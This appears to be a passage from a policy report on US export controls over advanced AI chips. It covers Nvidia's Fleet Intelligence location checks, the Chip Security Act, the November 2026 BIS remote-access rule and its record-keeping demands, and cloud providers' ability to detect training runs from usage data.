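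The evidence on location is weaker. The dashboard sorts machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre, a state or a country, but the customer creates the zones and assigns machines to them, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. A compute zone is therefore the customer's own declaration, like the address on an end-user statement. The public internet address is better evidence, but still weak. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a draft technical standard whose authors include engineers from Intel and Oracle, describes location based on internet addresses as easy to falsify.

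Timing could place a firmer limit on where a chip is. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software also measures how long customers' systems take to communicate with Nvidia's servers. According to Tom's Hardware's account of that report, the resulting location estimate is about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation. TechInformed adds that Nvidia planned to enable the location feature first on Blackwell because its security controls are stronger than those of earlier generations. For enforcement, it matters a great deal whether the timed message is also the signed one, but Nvidia's descriptions of attestation don't mention timing.

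Nvidia holds the records on its own cloud service, but customers decide which machines to enrol, issue and revoke the tokens that machines need to join, and set how long the service keeps data (365 days by default). US export rules require companies to keep their records for five years, and in the Super Micro and Lui cases prosecutors brought charges about two and a half years after the alleged conduct began. With the default setting, the service would have deleted the location history for the first months of a similar scheme by the time of an indictment.

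Customers can also download an inventory report as a spreadsheet. This is convenient for an audit, but anyone can edit a spreadsheet, so BIS would do better to get the report directly from Nvidia. Even then, Nvidia has a commercial interest in the result, since it earns money from every chip sold and would face awkward questions if its own tool found thousands missing. The checks would better meet the independence requirement if BIS, or a contractor with no stake in chip sales, ran the timing servers and kept its own copy of the results.

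### From opt-in tool to condition of supply

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service". The agent could read data from a GPU but not change how it worked. Nvidia said its GPUs contained no hardware tracking technology, kill switches (which would let someone disable a chip remotely) or backdoors (which would give an outsider hidden access). Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that an opt-in tool was unlikely to do much against smuggling, since operators could refuse to take part.

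Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026. The service was free, and Nvidia had developed it with feedback from cloud companies including Lambda and IREN. In its technical post, Nvidia recommended the tool for finding faults and idle capacity and did not mention export controls.

Six months later Nvidia was promoting the same tool as a defence against smuggling. It made the announcement on 30 November, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress about chips reaching China. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes the company as saying the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits." Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

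The scope of the new requirement is uncertain. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that it applies to non-US neoclouds, while CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it applies to "some" overseas neoclouds. Under either account, Megaspeed would be an obvious candidate, but a manufacturer that bought servers for its own use would not, nor would a shipping company like those that paid Earthmade.

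Nvidia has set no public deadline for the requirement and has not explained how auditors will verify location, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports. It has also not announced any penalties or enforcement procedures, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. For now, the requirement exists only between Nvidia and its customers.

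That still gives Nvidia some leverage, because a neocloud that can't buy the next generation of chips will struggle to compete. Huang told senators on 3 December that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after the company blocked some inspections of shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). But a refusal to sell affects only future purchases. Megaspeed had already spent roughly $2 billion, and the threat of one would not deter a shell company set up for a single large order.

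BIS could make the requirement binding without waiting for Congress. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, and BIS could make using Fleet Intelligence a condition of approval. Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would promise to use the tool if it helped customers get approved.

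### How many chips it covers

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch's total includes other makers' chips, so the tool covers a higher share of Nvidia's own, but even if Nvidia made only half of the total, that share would be around 1%. The 100,000 figure is also lower than Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024.

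Self-selection is a bigger problem than the low number of chips in the system. Until the end of November, all of those chips belonged to customers that had chosen to install the agent, so a clean record among them is weak evidence about everyone else's chips. The new requirement should help, because it applies to companies that might have preferred to decline.

It could still leave gaps within a single company. The dashboard shows only enrolled machines, so if a neocloud bought 10,000 chips and enrolled 8,000, its inventory of 8,000 would look complete. Nvidia or BIS would have to compare the enrolled serial numbers with a list of what the company had bought to notice the other 2,000.

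Nvidia may not have such a list for every buyer. It sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell complete machines to distributors and data centres. Huang blamed this chain when he acknowledged at the Senate hearing that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips to China. The Korea Times quotes him as saying that diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". If he is right, a location requirement also needs a rule that each seller pass on the serial numbers and the name of the next buyer, because otherwise nobody can tell which chips should be responding to location checks.

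### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a matching bill in the House. As introduced, the Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical device, as long as it was feasible when the Act became law. A tool like Fleet Intelligence might therefore qualify, as might a purpose-built circuit or a tracking device attached to the server.

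The bill would also require a company with permission to export a chip to inform BIS promptly if it obtained credible information that the chip was somewhere other than the authorised location, that a different user had it, or that someone had tampered with the chip or its location mechanism. Commerce could keep its own record of where exported chips are and who uses them. A year after enactment, officials would assess whether to add further mechanisms.

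This would supply much of what Nvidia's requirement lacks. The duty would come from export law, so a breach could bring penalties beyond the loss of a supplier. The duty would also apply to other chip makers and to buyers that are not neoclouds, and companies would have to report suspicious results.

The requirement would still have two weaknesses. It applies at export, so it would do little about chips already abroad unless their owners agreed to install software. A missing reply also probably would not count as "credible information" that something is wrong, since an idle chip does not reply either. Unless Commerce wrote a separate rule on missing replies, exporters could legally ignore the most common warning sign.

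The House bill passed committee in March 2026. By early December it was part of the negotiations over the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported on 4 December that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include it in the defence bill. Unnamed people familiar with the talks said the House bill had changed little. Both chambers still had to vote on the final package.

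Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Chip Security Act, told reporters before Huang's hearing that a tag on exported chips should show which country they go to. Timing a chip's reply can identify the country if the data centre is far from any border, but not if it is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

### Whether the checks are feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, has called the mechanisms in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." A former congressman quotes this in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion article urging lawmakers to leave the act and two other export bills out of the defence package.

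Foster disagrees. An Illinois Democrat who worked as a particle physicist and designed computer chips before entering politics, he told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. The Decoder, citing Reuters, also reports that software experts consider location verification possible.

Nvidia has since required customers to verify the location of their chips with its software, which supports Foster's basic point that such verification is feasible. The association's warning is stronger if the standard requires more than an approximate location on recent hardware. Nobody has shown publicly that the method works across millions of chips of several generations, with reliable results from sites that restrict internet access. The word "untested" is also fair, because Nvidia has published no figures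 on how often Fleet Intelligence locates a chip correctly. The number of GPUs it monitors is not a measure of its accuracy.

Commerce could run such a test cheaply before the rules took effect. It could ask several data centres in known places to have their chips answer timing servers for a month, then publish how many replies arrived fast enough to rule out a restricted country and how many chips failed to answer. The second number matters most for cost, because under the rules each such failure would be a false alarm that takes up an inspector's time.

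### Security, privacy and foreign buyers

In August 2025 Nvidia argued on security grounds against building controls into exported chips. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quotes the company as saying, "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". On this view, hackers could find and exploit any hidden means of access, regardless of which government had asked for it.

The argument is persuasive against secret access and remote disabling, but a location check needs neither. The owner knows about the check, the agent can't change the GPU's settings, and Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can see what it sends. Nvidia has relied on this distinction itself. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* quotes the company's earlier response to proposals for tracking hardware: "We don't install secret tracking devices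 in our products". Software that customers knowingly install doesn't contradict that statement.

Privacy is a better objection to Fleet Intelligence in its present form. The tool collects internal network addresses, software versions and hour-by-hour activity, which together would help an intruder find their way around the network and reveal a good deal about the operator's business. For an export check, a signed reply, a time and a serial number would be enough, and BIS could accept a version of the agent that sends only those. Krishnan and colleagues go further and propose privacy-preserving proofs that a workload is running in a permitted area.

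Foreign customers might distrust even a minimal version. After US politicians began calling for tracking, China's cybersecurity agency questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its products, which the company denied. The Townhall article warns that buyers elsewhere may choose other suppliers. It cites as a precedent Congress's 1998 decision to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US controls. The author voted for that law and now regards it as a mistake.

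The satellite precedent deserves some weight because the harm took years to appear and was hard to undo. But those rules required a munitions licence for each sale, a much heavier burden than installing free software. The article's other evidence is that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators within China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. US rules already restricted Nvidia there, and no location requirement existed, so the growth doesn't show how a buyer in Jakarta or São Paulo would react to one.

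Some buyers may prefer verification if they would otherwise be refused a licence. A neocloud in Malaysia that can show where its chips are every day has a better case for a licence than a competitor that offers only a signed form. How far this offsets the distrust probably depends on who sees the data. A customer might agree to report its chips' locations to BIS but object if Nvidia, which also supplies the customer's competitors, could see how busy its machines are.

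### The burden on honest firms

Location checks impose work on many firms to catch a few. Rudometkin told Martin that customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now had to go through "an entirely new layer of compliance". He supported the aim of weeding out bad buyers but worried that the November rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". Most of this work comes from licensing. Installing an agent is a small job for a company that already manages thousands of servers, and the inventory reports could replace some documents the company would otherwise have to prepare.

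Location checks would burden some chip owners more than others. A neocloud with ordinary internet connections may hardly notice them, but a bank, hospital or defence ministry that deliberately keeps its servers off the public internet would have to open a connection or accept inspection visits. A workable rule would let such owners choose inspection. It would also need a quick way to correct mistakes, because an honest company's replies could arrive too late if its network provider changes a route.

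### Chips that need a licence to run

In May 2025, Foster proposed a more forceful measure than location checks. Chips would check for a valid export licence before operating, and an unlicensed chip would not start.

A licensing system could use the same kind of key as attestation. BIS, or a body it appointed, would issue a signed digital licence for a particular chip, valid for, say, 90 days. The chip would verify the signature at start-up and again when the licence was due to expire. To renew, the owner would have to show that the chip was still in an approved place. An owner loses nothing by keeping a chip offline under a location check, but under a licensing system the chip would eventually stop working.

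Nvidia's security argument is much stronger against this proposal. A fault in the licensing system could shut down hospitals, banks and laboratories that had done nothing wrong. Anyone who stole the signing key could issue licences to smugglers. Foreign governments would have to accept that a decision in Washington could stop their data centres. Supporters can reply that the control would be public and documented, unlike a secret backdoor, but that would not make an accidental shutdown less harmful or reassure a government that expected a trade dispute with the United States.

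Longer licences would reduce the risk of accidental shutdowns but give smugglers more time to use diverted chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would take just over 18 days to complete the 4.4-million-chip-hour training run described in the first section. With a new 90-day licence, a smuggler could complete nearly five such runs before the chips stopped working. A one-week licence would interrupt the first run, but every lawful data centre would then need a successful renewal each week to keep its chips running.

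## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to computing power

A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that US rules barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but that these companies could still rent capacity in data centres abroad. For example, a company in Shanghai could rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and a location check would only confirm that the chip was where its owner said it would be.

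BIS acted against this with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (RIN 0694-AK50), which took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. A new section of the export regulations, 744.24, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS decides licence applications case by case.

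"Interim final" means the rule became binding before the public could comment. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still change the details.

### What the threshold measures

BIS calculates a chip's TPP from the manufacturer's performance claims. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the definition, which can be written as

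TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate rate (trillions per second) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It counts as two operations, so the first two terms give the chip's ordinary peak speed. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Including it prevents a chip from scoring higher just because it works faster on shorter, less precise numbers.

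An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The National Law Review article uses 15,832, based on a slightly less rounded speed. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group, so 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, exceed the threshold. With Nvidia's newer B200, 334 chips are enough. At the $282,000 per server in the Lui case, 95 H100 servers would cost about $27 million.

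Running for a year at 40% utilisation, 758 H100s could perform

758 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (31.5 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just under the European training threshold of 10^25. The 4.4-million-chip-hour run from the first section would take these chips about eight months.

They would draw a little under one megawatt before cooling, too little to detect reliably in satellite images. BIS guidance from May 2025 had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. A rental at the new threshold could also be a small part of a much larger site. Nobody can detect such a rental from outside, so enforcement depends on records of who the customers are and what they rent.

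TPP measures capacity but not how long a customer uses it. A Chinese company that rents 750 H100s for five years stays under the threshold and can perform about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that rents 10,000 for one day is far over it, although it performs less than a hundredth as much computation.

### The records that would prove compliance

Several features of the rule require information that a chip exporter would not normally have.

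| Feature | Record that would prove compliance | Who holds it now |
|---|---|---|
| Linked data centres count together | Dated log of chips allocated to each customer at every site, with network settings | The operator of each site |
| A later change of use can require a licence | The same allocation log, plus the supplier's written notice to the buyer | The operator, with a copy of the notice at the supplier |
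| Indirect customers count | The reseller's customer list and contracts | The reseller |
| Ownership counts up to the ultimate parent | Share registers and agreements that give someone control | The customer and its owners, and in part public registries |
| Training models for a covered company counts | Development contracts and records of who received the model | The customer and its client |
| Existing services have a 90-day transition | Customer contracts and allocations on 19 November 2026, and the licence | The operator, and BIS once the operator applies |
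| Some US-headquartered recipients are exempt from a separate licence | Monthly shipment reports | The exporter and BIS |

The operator's allocation log is the most important of these. Cloud companies already keep similar records for billing, but billing records identify the paying customer and may not identify its parent company or the people using the chips.

### Adding up sites and customers

Data centres are "linked" if they share resources and workloads as a single whole, and the rule covers "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure". An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by dividing one customer's chips between two connected buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider whether to keep computing for covered customers separate from the rest.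 To prove that two sites were separate on a past date, an operator would need the network settings from that date.

Suppose an operator in Johor rents 400 H100s to a Singaporean start-up, and its linked site in Jakarta rents another 400 to an Indonesian firm. Each contract comes to about 6.3 million TPP. If one company in Shenzhen owns both customers, the total is 12.7 million and the arrangement needs a licence, but no one could tell this from either contract alone.

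The rule is less clear if two unrelated Chinese companies own the customers. It refers to access for "companies", which suggests a single total for all covered customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends tracking the total for each customer group, and by that measure neither group would exceed the threshold. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator would calculate both the combined total and each group's total.

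Operators also need to know what share of their capacity covered companies use. BIS says a 2023 rule already requires a licence to export chips for a data centre if a covered company is its main remote user, with more than 50% of total computing capacity. A Chinese company that rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s has 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but its 60% share exceeds the 2023 rule's limit. If it rents 1,000 of 10,000, its share is only 10%, but it exceeds the new threshold.

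The totals can change after the chips arrive. BIS treats a switch to a restricted use as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chip stays in the same rack, and the operator needs authorisation whether or not it took part in the original import. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier that ships without a licence must tell the buyer about this duty. A copy of the notice shows that the operator knew the rule, but only the allocation log would show whether the operator followed it, and that log stays with the operator unless someone asks for it.

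### Customers behind customers

The rule also applies when a customer headquartered in an unrestricted country uses rented chips on behalf of a covered company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes three such cases: the customer trains models for a covered company, takes part in such training, or provides models to a covered company.

A data centre would struggle to detect any of these from its own records. If a Japanese software firm rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a client in Beijing, the contract with the client is in Tokyo, and the operator sees a Japanese customer with a genuine address and a normal workload. Katten suggests that operators ask customers how they will use the chips, prohibit resale and restricted uses by contract, and reserve the right to audit. The audit right is the most useful because the other two measures rely on the kind of promise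 that failed in the server cases.

Providing models could be a very broad category, since many developers publish their models for anyone to download, including Chinese companies. On a literal reading, a developer that rents foreign chips and publishes the resulting model might be providing it to covered companies. BIS probably didn't intend this, but if it did, no customer record could establish that covered companies had not obtained a published model.

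Ownership is easier to investigate because many countries keep company registers. But BIS expects data centres to check for direct or indirect "ownership or control", and control can come from a loan, a voting agreement or a nominee shareholder that a register does not show. BIS says in the rule's preamble that it wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. The list of countries also needs checking, since Katten names 24 besides Macau and National Law Review counts 22.

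### The transition and the monthly reports

Data centres that were already providing restricted access when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. After that, in the rule's words, they "face future export restrictions", which would matter to any operator that hopes to buy more chips.

The applications could give BIS its first systematic information about which foreign data centres serve Chinese companies and on what scale. But operators whose Chinese customers use more than half their capacity have the strongest reason to stay silent or to end those customers' contracts before the deadline. BIS says the suppliers of these operators' chips may have needed a licence since 2023, so an honest application could become evidence of an earlier violation. BIS encourages companies in this position to disclose the possible violation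 voluntarily, and Katten advises them to speak to a lawyer first.

The monthly reports concern the separate licence requirement for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports each transaction by the first business day of the following month. According to another National Law Review (2026) article, the report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

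BIS receives these reports regularly without having to request them, so it would easily notice a missing month. The reports would be more useful if they also had to include serial numbers, which BIS could compare with those of the chips that respond to location checks. They describe shipments, so a report that 5,000 chips went to an American company's site in Johor does not identify who rents them. The renter's identity still matters there because the 12,000,000 TPP control has no exemption for US-owned data centres abroad, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

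### When a data centre refuses to answer

The rule's most important provision for record-keeping is a note to section 744.24. A chip supplier must obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information to verify compliance, that is a "red flag". The supplier is then presumed to have knowledge of a restricted use, and must either resolve the red flag before shipping or apply for a licence.

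Export investigators usually have to show that a seller knew, or had good reason to believe, that a buyer would break the rules. Under this rule, BIS can start from the missing information. If a supplier receives no customer records and ships 2,000 chips without a licence, it has to explain how it resolved the doubt. The presumption also removes the advantage of not asking, because suppliers are supposed to collect the information.

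A supplier could sometimes resolve a red flag by counting chips. For example, an independent data centre with 5,000 H100s might refuse to name three customers who rent 400 chips between them. If the supplier can confirm that no covered company has access to the other 4,600, the unnamed customers cannot exceed the 758-chip threshold. The supplier would still need some assurance that these customers were not about to rent more. This approach would let some customers remain anonymous, but it depends on reliable figures for the whole site.

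Operators may have lawful reasons to refuse. A customer list is commercially sensitive, especially if the supplier also sells to the operator's competitors, and privacy or confidentiality duties may restrict what an operator can send abroad. An independent auditor could examine the full list and give the supplier only the total TPP that covered companies rent. This total would also be better evidence than a list the operator prepared itself, unless the operator chose a "friendly" auditor like the one in the Super Micro allegations.

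The presumption does little against false records. A company willing to forge a lease, as in the Super Micro allegations, could also forge a customer list. The supplier, which wants to make the sale, also decides whether it has resolved the red flag. Under the new rule, executives would find it harder to justify removing a compliance hold without an answer, but a plausible forged answer might be enough to release the shipment.

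The provision is also strongest just before a sale, because a data centre that wants more chips has a good reason to answer its supplier's questions. Once it has all the chips it needs, it can ignore the questions. BIS can still act against a restricted change of use, but it would have to learn of the change without the supplier's help.

### Earlier attempts at customer checks

The idea of making computing providers identify their customers is several years older than the rule. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of US cloud companies. The Commerce Department (2024) published its proposal in January 2024. That same year, Heim and colleagues argued more broadly that cloud companies should act as record keepers.

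Under the 2024 proposal, US providers would have had to verify the identities of foreign account holders and their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or benefit from an account. Providers would have collected this information themselves at the start of the customer relationship, whether or not anyone was buying chips. They would have kept the records for two years after a customer last used or closed an account, according to a summary in the National Law Review. The proposal also included duties for foreign resellers and provisions on training large AI models.

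The 2024 proposal had not become law by March 2025, according to the database entry for the Commerce Department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*. By then Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the two orders the proposal was meant to carry out. The 2026 rule regulates foreign data centres, mainly through their chip suppliers, whereas the 2024 proposal applied directly to American cloud companies.

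The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was broader than either. It would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exemptions for close allies and limits on the number sent to many other countries. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a buyer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. Large data-centre companies could have qualified for a general authorisation by reporting to BIS and keeping at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and certain allied countries.

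BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. In the meantime, Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warned that the government could resume enforcement, and noted that officials were already applying similar KYC conditions in individual deals. A January 2026 rule on certain chip sales to China also required exporters to identify their customers' remote users in countries of concern, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The November rule extended this kind of check to data centres around the world.

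The Diffusion Rule would have been easier to administer in one respect, because its limits depended mostly on how many chips each country or buyer received, which exporters can count from their own sales. The new threshold depends on how a data centre divides its chips among customers, which can change from day to day. But the new rule requires no licence for most ordinary sales outside the five diversion-risk countries, as long as the data centre can account for its customers.

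### Whether BIS may regulate rented computing

Export law traditionally concerns goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands. BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends none of these to the user. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* dates this position to nearly twenty years ago, and cloud companies built their businesses around it.

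BIS can argue that the new rule regulates chips and their uses. Sending chips to a foreign data centre is a physical export, and US export rules already restrict some goods according to what the buyer will do with them. The argument is weaker for chips that an operator installed years ago. If the operator accepts a new Chinese customer, BIS calls the change a transfer, even though no chip moves and no one receives hardware. WilmerHale also notes that BIS does not say which existing prohibition the 90-day transition licences would lift.

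BIS's earlier backing for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit authority over remote access to controlled items, supports the critics. WilmerHale infers from it that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief, also argues for legislation because current controls do not clearly reach rented computing power. It criticises the Senate version of the Act for defining cloud services too narrowly.

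The House passed the Act on 12 January 2026, as Latham & Watkins report, and the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. It had not become law as of early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

BIS's claim that its 50% test has applied since 2023 is also disputed. BIS argues that the older rule covers exports "for an entity" in a restricted country and that a majority user fits that description. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". BIS made a similar argument in May 2026 about chip purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) quotes a BIS spokesperson as saying that the agency's guidance clarified licence requirements in place since 2023.

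The dispute over the older rule creates a record-keeping problem. A data centre that believed it could lawfully rent to Chinese companies had no reason to log what share of its capacity they used each day. If BIS now investigates a 2024 contract, the operator may be unable to prove that the share stayed below 50%. Requiring the log from November 2026 onwards is reasonable, but penalising an operator for not having kept one in 2024 is much harder to justify.

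A successful legal challenge might not remove the whole rule. The duty to ask about customers before a new shipment has the clearest connection to an export, so it would be the most likely to survive. Controls on later changes of use seem more vulnerable. Without them, an operator could pass the supplier's check, receive its chips and take on a large Chinese customer the next month, as long as it had not planned to when it bought the chips.

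### Objections to the threshold

Most of the early criticism of the threshold has come from law firms that advise chip and data-centre companies. WilmerHale call it "notably low", since the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence. That comparison is imperfect, because the Diffusion Rule's 26,900,000 TPP was an annual limit on shipments to one buyer, while the new figure limits access for covered companies at any time. Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important subjects in industry comments.

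Whether the threshold is too low depends on what BIS wants to prevent. The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from restricted countries to train advanced models. If the concern is only the very largest models, the threshold is strict, because a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years on 758 H100s. But the same chips could train a model the size of Llama 3 70B in eight months, and many companies would rent chips to adapt or run existing models, which can take far less computing power.

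A low threshold also limits what a company can gain by spreading its rentals across data centres. With ten unrelated data centres, a Chinese customer could rent about 7,500 H100s while staying under the new threshold at each one. With a threshold of 26,900,000 TPP per data centre, it could rent about 17,000. But the low threshold means suppliers must collect customer information from many more data centres, including some with only a hundred or so servers. BIS could reduce that burden by publishing a standard form and saying which evidence will resolve a red flag.

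### What the rule leaves unmetered

The ten-data-centre example shows the largest gap in the records, which is that no one has to combine the logs of separate companies. The gap remains even if each operator keeps an accurate log and answers every question from its supplier. Slow connections would make it difficult to train one large model across all ten sites, but a customer could more easily train several smaller models or serve users from each site separately. If the customer connected the sites with its own software, they might count as linked, but the operators would not necessarily know about one another. A confidential register, with each operator reporting covered customers' rentals to BIS, would solve much of this problem.

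The rule also doesn't cover computing power inside the United States, because chips in an American data centre have not left the country. Under section 744.24 alone, a Chinese company that cannot rent 1,000 H100s in Johor without a licence could rent them in Virginia without one. US investigators can more easily obtain records from a company in Virginia, but they first need a reason to look. The 2024 proposal would have required identity checks on such customers.

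The rule also does not require anyone to measure what the rented chips do, although one exemption depends on how they are used. It covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that users see in online shops and social media, and applies only if the computing is used exclusively for such systems. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP it can use and what checks the supplier made. Katten point to a passage in the preamble that seems to require a licence for such systems after 90 days, so it is uncertain how long operators can rely on the exemption.

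The same chips could run a recommender system during the day and train a language model at night. The customer's name, TPP and declared purpose would be the same for both, so an operator would need to tell the two workloads apart by monitoring the chips' activity.

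## Cloud providers as monitors: detecting unusual use of compute

A cloud company can often tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one without opening the customer's files. Training produces a recognisable pattern of chip activity, and the company already measures its machines' performance. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that governments build on such measurements and give cloud companies a formal role in enforcing AI rules. Each large provider serves many AI developers, so a regulator could keep track of many developers by dealing with a few firms.

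### Four jobs for a cloud company

The proposal gives cloud companies four jobs. As securers, they would protect the models and training data on their machines from theft. As record keepers, they would store who used which chips and for how long. As verifiers, they would check customers' claims, for example that someone had trained several small models rather than one large one. As enforcers, they would refuse or withdraw access, and could hold back chips for a large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government.

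Cloud companies could already do much of this when the proposal came out, since they kept most of the records and could close any account. Drawing on six interviews with providers and on published privacy policies, Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could probably also recognise large training runs and estimate their size. But providers could not tell which model a customer was running, or what data it was being trained on, without reading the customer's files. The providers' security would stop opportunistic thieves but not state-backed hackers.

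Heim and colleagues used US Executive Order 14110 as their test case. It required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It also required owners of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 101,000 H100s, to report the clusters' locations. By the hardware formula in the first section, a cluster about a third of that size, with about 32,500 H100s, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The order gave officials no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer's training run because of what the model might later do.

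President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the reporting duties the proposal was meant to support. The November 2026 rule on remote access has brought back some customer checks, but it sets no size above which a cloud company must report a training run.

How customers use rented chips still matters under export law. In May 2025, BIS said that supplying advanced chips to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese firms is a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

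### What providers record without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues sort the available information by how close it comes to the customer's own work.

| Type of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Often |
| Billing data | Chip type and number, hours of use | Yes | Hardly ever |
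| Cluster data | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes | Only by changing the workload, probably at some cost in speed |
| Machine data | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Only by changing the workload, probably at some cost in speed |
| Workload contents | Code, training data, settings | No | Not applicable |

Even a customer that gives a false name can't easily misstate how many chips it uses, because the provider allocates them. Billing data therefore put an upper limit on what each customer could have trained. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation. A customer with 1,000 H100s would need eight years, so a provider looking for runs of that size can ignore that customer.

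The limit depends on the assumptions used to calculate it. Heim and colleagues estimate that such a run would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the same utilisation, the formula in the first section gives about 38,000. A provider that checked only customers with 60,000 chips or more could miss the run, so a regulator would have to specify the formula and the peak speed along with the threshold.

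### What training looks like from outside

A computer training a model makes predictions, works out how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters. Running a finished model, called inference, requires only the predictions. The update depends more on moving data through memory than on calculation, so power draw falls briefly each time. These regular dips are one of the clearest signs of training.

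Scale and network traffic provide further clues. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with heavy, regular traffic between them and little to or from the internet. The load on a chatbot service, by contrast, usually rises and falls with the number of users, and the service constantly receives questions and sends answers over the internet.

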